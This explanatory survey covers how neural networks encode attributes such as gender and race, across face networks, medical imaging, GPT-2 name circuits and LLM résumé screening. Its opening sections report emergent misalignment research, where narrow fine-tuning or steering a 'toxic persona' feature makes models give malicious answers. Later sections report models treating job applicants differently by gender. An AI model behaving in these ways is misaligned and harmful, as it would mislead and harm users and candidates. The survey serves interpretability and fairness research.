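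Further experiments support parts of this account. Emergent misalignment also appeared when the researchers gave a model a numerical reward for each bad answer instead of showing it thousands of written ones. A number carries much less information than a written answer, which suggests that the model already contained a representation of the broader behaviour. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model did not yet misbehave in any tests.

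Fine-tuning also weakened other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined those whose activations had fallen most. Many responded to explanations and sensible advice, and the one that fell furthest was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought malicious answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But weakening such features in the original model often had little effect, so strengthening them seems to suppress the bad behaviour more than weakening them causes it.

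Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. In one model, strengthening a single feature without any harmful fine-tuning produced them 62% of the time. To check whether simply disturbing the activations could explain this, they did the same with randomly chosen features that had also become more active. In the three models with reported averages, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2–5% for the features selected by meaning.

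They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features came from predicting ordinary text, though the documents were a substitute for the models' training data, which is not public. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers more direct evidence about timing, because it identifies persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

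Other findings fit this explanation less well. Fine-tuning on the villain stories themselves did not reliably make a model misaligned, whereas artificial questions and answers with the same content did, so the form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues also found that most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to harmful behaviour, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict how strongly it affected the answers. Steering shows that a persona feature can produce the misbehaviour, but this is weaker evidence that fine-tuning produces it through that feature.

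*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery was due to a difference in answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

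## Personal attributes in networks trained on images

A face-recognition network learns to identify people. Its training images need no labels for gender, glasses or the direction of the face, yet researchers have read all three from such networks. Others have read patients' race and sex from networks trained to detect disease. It is harder to establish whether the networks use these attributes, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

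### Gender and viewpoint in face networks

Gender helps to tell people apart, so training a network to identify people should favour features that encode gender. Picking out one person among 58,020 takes about 15.8 bits of information, and gender provides nearly one bit. Viewpoint should only make identification harder, because the network has to identify the same person whether they face the camera or look to the side.

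In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) found information about both gender and the angle of the face in a network trained to identify people. The 101-layer network had learned to identify 58,020 people from 5.7 million images. They removed its output layer and examined the 512 units below it, using about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people. A linear classifier using all 512 units got the gender right for 91.1% of the photographs, compared with 57% for answering "male" every time. The classifier was always tested on people it had not been trained on. A linear regression estimated the angle of the face to within about 7 degrees.

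Viewpoint can survive partly because training only requires the network to separate identities. If viewpoint lies along a direction that the identity output ignores, it adds nothing to the error, so reducing the error doesn't require removing it. Parde and colleagues found an arrangement of this kind, in which the directions where activations varied most mainly carried identity and viewpoint lay mostly in directions with little variation.

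### Weak units and strong units

Parde and colleagues found that single units carried very little information about gender. On average, identity explained 69% of the variation in a unit's activation and gender explained 0.45%. Even in the most gender-sensitive unit, gender explained only 4.1%.

Such weak units can together reach 91.1% accuracy because their small differences accumulate. In a typical unit, the average activations for men and women differ by about 0.13 standard deviations, enough to classify 53% of faces correctly. The units are almost uncorrelated, so combining 512 of them multiplies the difference by about √512, or 23, to about 3 standard deviations. If the activations follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 94% of the time.

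Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, seem to contradict this. In their face network, the best single neuron for each attribute predicted gender with 96.2% accuracy, eyeglasses with 96.1% and hats with 96.3%. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, gender would have to explain about three quarters of the gender neuron's variation, so reporting accuracy instead of variation doesn't fully account for the disagreement.

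| | Parde and colleagues | Diniz and Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 101 layers | 50 layers, average of six training runs |
| Layers examined | The last one before the output | All convolutional layers |
| Units | All 512, and random subsets of them | The best of the eight top-ranked neurons in each layer |
| Baseline | Shuffled activations | Networks trained to predict the attributes |
| Best single unit for gender | Gender explains 4.1% of the variation | 96.2% accuracy |

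Selection accounts for part of the difference. Some of the layers searched have more than 800,000 activations, which gives far more chances of finding an accurate one. But Diniz and Schwartz chose the neurons on one set of images and measured their accuracy on another, so luck can't explain much of the 96.2% accuracy.

The choice of layer probably matters more. When Diniz and Schwartz used only the eight top-ranked neurons of each layer, accuracy was close to that of the whole layer in the middle of the network, but well below it in the last layers for most attributes. They suggest that neurons in the last layers begin to specialise in identity, which spreads each attribute over many neurons. Parde and colleagues examined only the end of their network. They argue that there is no reason to expect single units there to match meaningful properties, much as Elhage and colleagues argued for the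 numbers in a transformer's residual stream.

Both results could therefore be right, with gender concentrated in a few neurons midway through the network and spread out near the output. Confirming this would require running the same search on every layer of one network with the same photographs. The search should also include an untrained copy, since Baek and colleagues found hundreds of face-selective units in a network with random weights. For rare attributes, it would help to know the accuracy of giving the same answer for every face. If only one face in twenty had a hat, always answering "no hat" would be 95% accurate.

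A neuron that predicts gender may also be responding to something correlated with gender. In the same network, a single neuron predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick with 89.6% accuracy. The face network that Xu and colleagues tested depended heavily on facial colouring.

Neither study shows that face networks use gender to identify people, because neither changed the gender information and checked the identifications. Diniz and Schwartz infer from the high accuracies for hats and eyeglasses that these are relevant to recognition, since people tend to have favourite accessories. Such a shortcut is plausible, but viewpoint was also readable, and it doesn't help tell people apart. Their other results suggest only that training discards some of the information that doesn't help with identity, because properties that vary between photographs of the same person, such as blur and mouth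 position, became harder to read in deeper layers.

### Reading race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that a patient's race can't be seen in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient from a group gets a higher score than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks reached 0.94–0.99 on chest X-rays and stayed above 0.9 on X-rays from other datasets. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

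The researchers then tested what the networks might be using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove bone. The AUC was still 0.96, though some bone may have remained. Networks trained on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment did about as well, so differences between scanners are an unlikely explanation.

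Damaging the images didn't isolate the cue for race either. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for nearly full performance. When a filter left only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it. Disease may partly explain the predictions, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. However, balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

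There may be no single cue. Gichoya and colleagues say that many features together could be partly responsible, and the 512 face units show how well many weak signals can work together. Race in this study is a social category, which can be associated with many small physical and medical differences.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. The study reports that the model encoded sex, age and race "beyond human levels".

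### What disease training adds

The networks in Gichoya and colleagues' main experiments had race as their target, so those results show that the images contain the information. They don't show that a network trained to detect disease would learn it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested this by training linear probes for race on disease-detection networks and on two networks that had never been trained on an X-ray. These are the AUCs on one large dataset:

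| Network probed | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was no easier to predict from the disease network's features than from those of a network trained on everyday photographs. Most of the signal was present even in a network with random weights. A network trained to predict race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher on race than the disease network, so the disease network had not developed anything like a dedicated race detector.

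*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar result for networks that estimate breast density. Race could be predicted from these networks with AUCs of 0.79–0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race, whether or not their training data included variation in race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) cites cancer models that also retained information about race in their representations of tissue slides.

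### Whether the diagnosis depends on it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared 3,456 chest X-ray models that differed in their task, training method and settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could read age, race or sex, and how much more often the model missed disease in one group than in another. The two measures were positively correlated, at 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is free of disease, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

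Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use these attributes as shortcuts. The correlations support this conclusion but don't prove it, because a training setting that makes race easier to read could also change the errors in some other way.

Removing the attribute is a more direct test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took 230,697 X-rays and six image networks, four of them trained on everyday pictures and two on biomedical images. They subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained a linear disease classifier on the rest, and recorded how far its AUC fell. The averages over ten findings were:

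| Attribute | AUC for reading it | Fall in AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but almost the least useful. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the data was the best predictor of the fall, explaining about half of its variation. This is expected if a classifier uses whatever reduces its error.

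The method removes only linear information. Afterwards, a small nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might have used the remaining information. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method, and sex and race again mattered least of the five attributes tested.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) found that removing age and sex together reduced the accuracy of disease predictions in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 0.013–0.026 in AUC on chest X-rays and by up to 0.090 on photographs of the retina. The removal of age explains much of the apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues, who also found that removing age reduced accuracy, by 0.012.

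Sharma set out to separate two possible explanations for a fall in accuracy. The classifier may treat old-looking eyes as diseased because the patients with glaucoma in the data are older. Or ageing and glaucoma may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing age also removes real signs of glaucoma. Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, then retrained the classifier and removed the attributes again. Age and sex no longer predicted disease in these pairs, so accuracy would still fall only if ageing and glaucoma change the eye in similar ways.

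After Sharma subtracted the effect of removing randomly reassigned attributes, no fall was larger than 0.005, although one small dataset could be matched only on age. The classifiers had therefore mainly been using age and sex as shortcuts. The test could still miss a small overlap. When Sharma planted a weak overlap in the retinal data, the measured effect was only 0.004.

Using age isn't always a mistake, since doctors also consider it. But in the dataset with the largest drops, the healthy volunteers happened to be younger than the patients. A classifier that learned this age gap would overestimate risk for healthy older people elsewhere.

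Another approach is to change the image instead of the activations. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if the patient had a different race or sex, then checked whether the diagnosis changed. On artificial test cases, the method detected 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. If 10 models in 100 were biased, it would flag about 30, of which about 20 would be fair. The method also assumes that redrawing the X-ray to change race leaves everything medically important the same, which is hard to check because nobody knows which parts of an X-ray reveal race.

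### From scores to errors

None of these studies followed doctors' decisions or patients' treatment. A model's score affects a patient only after someone chooses a threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal and someone acts on the result. Several studies measured errors at a threshold, and those errors can differ between groups even when the model ranks patients equally well in each.

Suppose three healthy patients in one group score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three ill ones score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 separates them perfectly. If every score in a second group is 0.15 higher, the ranking within that group is still perfect, but a threshold of 0.4 now gives a false alarm for the healthy patient who scores 0.45.

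*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. At each of two hospitals, no model ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. But at the shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

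Kim and colleagues reported that ranking performance, measured by AUC, differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. Chance alone would produce some gap, especially when some groups are small, and the four groups' average AUCs were nearly equal. Removing race from the activations barely changed the gap.

Lotfinia and colleagues found the same differences in false alarms when they built classifiers on a network with random weights. Unequal errors therefore don't require a learned race detector. The classifiers could still have learned to use race, because random weights preserve some information about it.

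The mix of patients can also produce unequal errors. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, the model wrongly classified 25% of X-rays from ill Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% for ill White patients. After they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease frequency, the figures were 21% and 20%. In their other dataset, even after balancing, the model detected 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race to produce this difference, but could not rule it out. Label errors are another possible cause. If doctors had missed the condition more often in one group, the labels would contain the same mistakes, and resampling could not correct them.

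## From a first name to likely gender in text models

A photograph of a person contains physical cues to gender, but a first name has very few. Apart from the spelling, nothing in a text model's input makes Maria more like Anna than like Thomas, so the model has to learn the connection between names and gender.

### How training gives a name a likely gender

Knowing a name's usual gender helps a language model predict the pronouns that follow it. A simplified example shows how this changes the name's representation. Suppose the model only has to choose between "she" and "he" after a name, and let g be a number that it reads from the name's representation. The probability of "she" is then:

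p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Here e is about 2.718. When g is zero, p is 50%. A positive g favours "she" and a negative g favours "he". With the standard loss for choosing among words, each "she" after the name raises g by the step size times (1 − p), and each "he" lowers it by the step size times p. If g starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, one "she" raises p to 51%, ten in a row raise p to about 61%, and a hundred raise p to about 90%. If "she" follows the name 95% of the time, the increases and decreases balance when p reaches 95%.

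In a real model, g would be a direction in the running representation. Names come to share this direction because the same weights turn the representation into a probability for "she" whichever name came before. Errors after "Maria" and "Anna" therefore push the two embeddings the same way. Later layers can then use the direction to predict other words, such as "actress" or "husband". This is feature recall, because the prompt supplies only the name and the gender comes from the weights.

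What the model learns is how writers usually refer to people with that name, which may be wrong for any particular person.

### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers found gender associations in word representations before transformers existed. The word embeddings of that time gave each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. The title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues contains its best-known example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* To complete the analogy, one subtracts the list for "man" from the list for "computer programmer", adds the list for "woman", and looks for the word whose list is closest to the result.

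Nothing in the definition of a programmer implies the answer "homemaker". Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, cite this work as early evidence that embeddings encode stereotypes about groups of people. The work shows that these associations can be read from the embeddings, but not that a system built on the embeddings would use them in a decision.

### From "Dave" to "he" in GPT-2

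GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, should complete the prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The final word, "isn't", doesn't indicate gender. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) points out that attention therefore has to move this information there from an earlier word, here "Dave". Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages over the text.

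Mathwin and colleagues traced the route in 2023 using an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each connection between two parts of the model, it substitutes the signal from a neutral prompt, such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't", and deletes the connection if the prediction hardly changes. On 100 prompts, the surviving connections formed this path, counting layers from zero:

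1. At the name, an attention head and the feedforward block in layer 0 process the embedding. The feedforward blocks in layers 3 and 5 process it further.
2. Attention heads in layers 4 and 6 carry the result from the name to the word "is", where the feedforward block in layer 7 combines several signals.
3. Attention heads in layers 9 and 10 carry the information from "is" to the end of the prompt. The feedforward blocks in layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the choice of pronoun.

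By the middle of the network, the representation of "is" encodes Dave's likely gender. Someone who examined only the representation of the name would miss this step. Mathwin and colleagues checked that the attention heads attend to these words when the model runs normally, and intervened on the path through "is".

The map is probably incomplete, because when either of two signals is enough to produce an output, the algorithm tends to find one and delete the other. The neutral prompt contains no name, so some of the surviving connections may respond to the presence of a name instead of its gender. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the choice of comparison prompt changes which parts such methods find, and that a circuit found with one sentence pattern may not hold for paraphrases.

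Larger models appear to use much of the same machinery for names, definitions and stereotypes. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared circuits for prompts such as "Mary is nice, isn't", "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each type of prompt, then tested it on the other types. Circuits for stereotyped words such as "nurse" worked well on words that are female by definition, such as "sister", and vice versa. Circuits for names transferred least well, possibly because the model processes names separately at first and then passes the result to shared machinery for gender, although the paper did not test that explanation.

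### Changing the pronoun from inside the model

If a model uses these representations to choose pronouns, changing them should change the pronouns. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split attention heads and feedforward blocks into separate directions and found some that consistently favoured "he" or "she". Strengthening or weakening those directions reliably changed the model's prediction.

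*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares four ways of converting the final hidden state of Llama-2-7B from one gender to the other. After each conversion, the researchers checked which gender's words the model gave higher probability. They also trained a new probe to recover the original gender from the converted state.

| Method | Model prefers the new gender's words | Probe recovers the original gender |
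|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| The paper's own method | 99.2% | 63.3% |

All four methods usually reversed the preference, which is strong evidence that the output depends on this representation. But the original gender became easier to read after three of them, probably because these methods move every state in a predictable way that a new probe can learn to reverse. The paper's own method left less information about the original gender but also damaged other information, reducing a probe's accuracy at reading the person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

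Words other than first names can also suggest a likely gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes an experiment in which OLMo-7B-Instruct wrote descriptions of imaginary patients with a given disease. In one example, the model made a patient with multiple sclerosis a woman. The researchers took the activations for the word "male" in one middle layer and inserted them at the last token of the disease's name. At normal strength this had no effect, but at twice the strength or more, the patient became a man in every description. The disease's name had evidently acquired a likely gender, much as a first name does. Because the change required extra strength, it is less clear how much this location matters when the model runs without intervention.

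### Unisex, foreign and rare names

If "she" and "he" follow a name equally often, g stays near zero and the model's prediction of gender depends on the rest of the text. But g could also be near zero because the name hardly ever appeared in the training data, or because writers refer to the person as "they". A single direction can't distinguish these cases. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) treats neutral wording as a separate category and looks for neurons associated with feminine, masculine and neutral wording.

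A strongly gendered name can also override an explicit gender word in the text. *PaPaformer* (2025) tested small language models on the opening of a children's story. After "There was a little girl", they all continued with "She". When the prompt was "There was a little girl named Timmy", one model wrote that Timmy loved to play outside, then called Timmy "He". This is one continuation from a very small model, and a larger one would probably give more weight to "girl". *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) describes a way to measure such conflicts. The method replaces the information that attention takes from one word, such as the name, with information from a text about someone of the opposite gender, and records how far the probability of the correct word falls.

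Other names are usually men's names in some countries and women's names in others. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. A model trained mostly on American text would learn a positive g for Andrea. To correct this for an Italian Andrea, later layers would have to combine the name with other evidence, such as an Italian surname or a degree from Bologna. A large model could learn to do this, but it would reduce the training loss only slightly if Italian Andreas are rare in the training text.

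A model has few chances to learn the likely gender of a rare name. In the simplified example, ten occurrences moved the prediction only to 61%. However, tokenisers usually split rare names into pieces, and a familiar ending can suggest a gender. In Japanese, the last sound of a name together with its last written character is a very strong signal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 15,058 children's names in which this combination had an association of 0.83 with gender, where 1 is perfect. A model that relies on endings will still misjudge exceptions. For example, an English-language model that associates names ending in "a" with women could be wrong about Luca or Nikita.

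Hiring experiments mostly avoid these cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names that are common enough in American records and strongly associated with one racial group, and assigns each name the gender of most people who have it. Hoffstedde and colleagues exclude names whose pronunciation is used for both boys and girls. These choices make the experiments easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to an applicant called Andrea. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate or objectionable.

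### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon began developing the best-known biased hiring system in 2014. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. Amazon trained it on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way.

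According to Dastin's sources, the tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two unnamed women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but this did not rule out other forms of discrimination. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

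Dastin does not mention first names, so the case is not evidence that the tool inferred gender from them. He does not describe a deep network either. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms. A model with one weight for each term could have penalised "women's" without representing gender internally, much as the hiring model in the earlier example could have learned a separate penalty for each name. Dastin also does not say what counted as a correct answer during training, so the models may have copied past hiring decisions or favoured résumés that resembled those of a mostly male group.

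It is also unclear whether the tool affected anyone's application. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied only on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Guessing occupations from biographies

Researchers can study a similar problem in public data. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each biography began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The team removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

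They compared three kinds of classifier. The first had a weight for each word, the second used the average of the words' embeddings, and the third was a deep network that processed the words in order, forwards and backwards. They trained each once on the full text and once on text without explicit gender indicators, meaning the person's first name, pronouns such as "she", and titles such as "Mrs".

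For each occupation, the study compared how often a classifier correctly recognised women and men. With the full text, the word-weight classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would make an existing imbalance worse.

The same pattern held across occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised its women relative to its men. The table gives the correlation between the share of women and this difference in recognition, with and without the gender indicators. The last column gives the percentage of predictions that changed when the researchers deleted first names and swapped the other indicators, such as "she" for "he".

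| Classifier | Correlation with indicators | Correlation without indicators | Predictions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Deep network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The swap shows that the classifiers used explicit gender indicators for some people. For example, a classifier predicted the occupation "model" for some female rappers, but correctly predicted "rapper" once the text used male pronouns. The swap can't show how much first names contributed, because the researchers deleted them at the same time as they changed the pronouns and titles.

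Removing the indicators narrowed the gaps and hardly affected overall accuracy. But on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, new classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining words with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most informative, and the deep network gave "women" more attention when the explicit indicators were removed.

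De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained the deep network on biographies without pronouns, then tested it on biographies that included "she". This network gave "she" even more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from earlier training on web text. In those embeddings, "she" would have been close to words such as "women", which the network had learned to use in classifying occupations.

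Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what affects a decision. The network also attended to "women" in occupations where it recognised women and men about equally well, so using gender does not always produce a gap in recognition between them.

### Three résumé experiments from 2026

More recent studies ask general-purpose language models to act as recruiters. The basic method is to give a model the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the answers. Hoffstedde and colleagues did this in Japanese. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models whether to hire the candidate and what to pay them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording of the résumé.

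| | Gerszberg and colleagues | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Keita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 2 (three sizes), Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral |
| Résumés | 120 | 60 | 2,484 |
| What differed | First name, or pronouns after a neutral name | First name | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording |
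| Main result | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired, but most models offered them less pay | Women scored 0.162 points higher out of 10 | Men's estimated salaries 0.98–2.82% higher |

None of the three papers tested the strongest models of late 2026. The models in Gerszberg and colleagues' paper are especially old because it is based on a 2024 thesis.

The Japanese experiment best isolates the effect of the first name, using 12 pairs of names that all have the surname Sato. The 0.162-point advantage for women is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The advantage varied between models, and for Llama 3.3 70B alone it was not statistically significant. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference overall.

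Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced the names with a placeholder. In the four models they could test this way, the gap fell from 0.139 to 0.004 points. They present this as evidence that gender affects the score mainly through the name. But without the names, the two versions of each résumé were identical, so the gap had to disappear. The experiment shows that the name is enough to change the score, but not how much the models would rely on other cues in real résumés, where men and women may also differ in their hobbies, schools and choice of words.

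Gerszberg and colleagues compared two ways of signalling gender. One set of résumés had common male or female names. The other had names that are about equally common for men and women, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The models usually favoured women for hiring with either set, so the effect does not require a gendered first name. Across all industries, women's pay was less than 3% below men's. In LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral, the pay gap was about twice as large with explicit pronouns as with gendered names, possibly because a pronoun is a clearer signal than a name.

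### Separating the name line from the wording

Keita and colleagues' main experiment changed both the name line and the description of each person. In one example, "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" was "technical" and a "technical lead". The higher salaries for men could therefore come from the name line or from the descriptions.

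To separate them, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line with each set of descriptions. They told the models to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. The table gives the percentage by which a male name line, or wording associated with men, raised the estimated salary. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

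| Model | Name line, recruiter | Wording, recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | −0.19* | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45* | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47* | 2.85 |

Wording made a difference in all eight cases, and the name line made a difference in four. An experiment that changed only names would have missed much of the gap, and one that changed everything together would have made names seem more important than they were. The name line combines the name, the title and the pronouns, so the effect of "Emily" alone is unknown.

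The wording effect also may not be a gender bias. A "technical lead" may do different work from a "people manager", and a model could rate the two differently without representing gender. Researchers would have to look inside the models to establish that gender is involved.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a model on 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated language. Replacing one prompt's activations with the other's changed the output most when done in the first eight of the model's 28 layers. Changing an early layer also changes the input to every layer above it, so a large effect is expected there and doesn't necessarily mean that the bias arises in those layers.

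### A direction for competence

A name could affect a hiring decision indirectly, by changing how competent the model represents the person as being. Fuentes and Mueller looked for such an effect in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others typical of beginners. They then subtracted the average activations for the beginners from those for the experts. The result is a direction, e, and the competence score for any other text with activations h is:

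E = h·e / |e|

As a check, they told the models the profession of someone asking a work-related question. The score was usually higher when the profession matched the question. They then used the direction in a hiring task with 111 résumés for an IT job, adding it to the activations or subtracting it and recording the percentage of candidates the model would hire:

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
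|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So the direction can change hiring decisions, but it is less certain that it represents competence in this task. In the Gemma models, hired candidates scored higher on average than rejected ones, but in Llama-3-8B the rejected candidates often scored higher. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that this model relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

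The evidence that gender affects the score is weaker. Fuentes and Mueller write that the models' representations respond to gender and race even when their outputs do not. But in the caption to their main results, they report no significant differences between genders or races. In the hiring task, the internal scores differed between groups, but no difference in hiring rates was significant.

They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. That is possible, but the steering results don't show that these particular differences affect the model's decisions. Adding the whole direction may change the activations far more than changing a name does. A better test would shift the score by the average difference between men and women and check whether any decisions change.

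### Why the same feature can favour either gender

Gerszberg and colleagues found that the same models could favour women for hiring and men for pay. This looks contradictory if one thinks of bias as a single attitude towards women. It is easier to explain if the model learns to represent gender in one step and learns what to do with it in another. In a simplified form:

hiring score = qualifications + a × g

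salary = usual pay + b × g

Here g is the likely gender, and a and b are the weights that connect it to the two answers. Suppose g is 1 for Maria and −1 for Thomas, a is 0.08 and b is −$500. Maria then scores 0.16 points higher than an equally qualified Thomas, but her salary is $1,000 lower. Predicting pronouns trains the model to represent g, but it does not determine the sign of a or b. In the earlier hiring example, the firm's decisions determined the sign, which would have been reversed if the firm had favoured women.

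For general-purpose models, the origin of these signs is uncertain. Text about salaries may associate women with lower pay, because women earn less on average. The preference for women in hiring may come from later training, in which developers reward answers that people approve of and discourage ones that seem discriminatory. Hoffstedde and colleagues consider this plausible, and Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models overcompensate. Neither study compared a model before and after such training, so neither can confirm this explanation.

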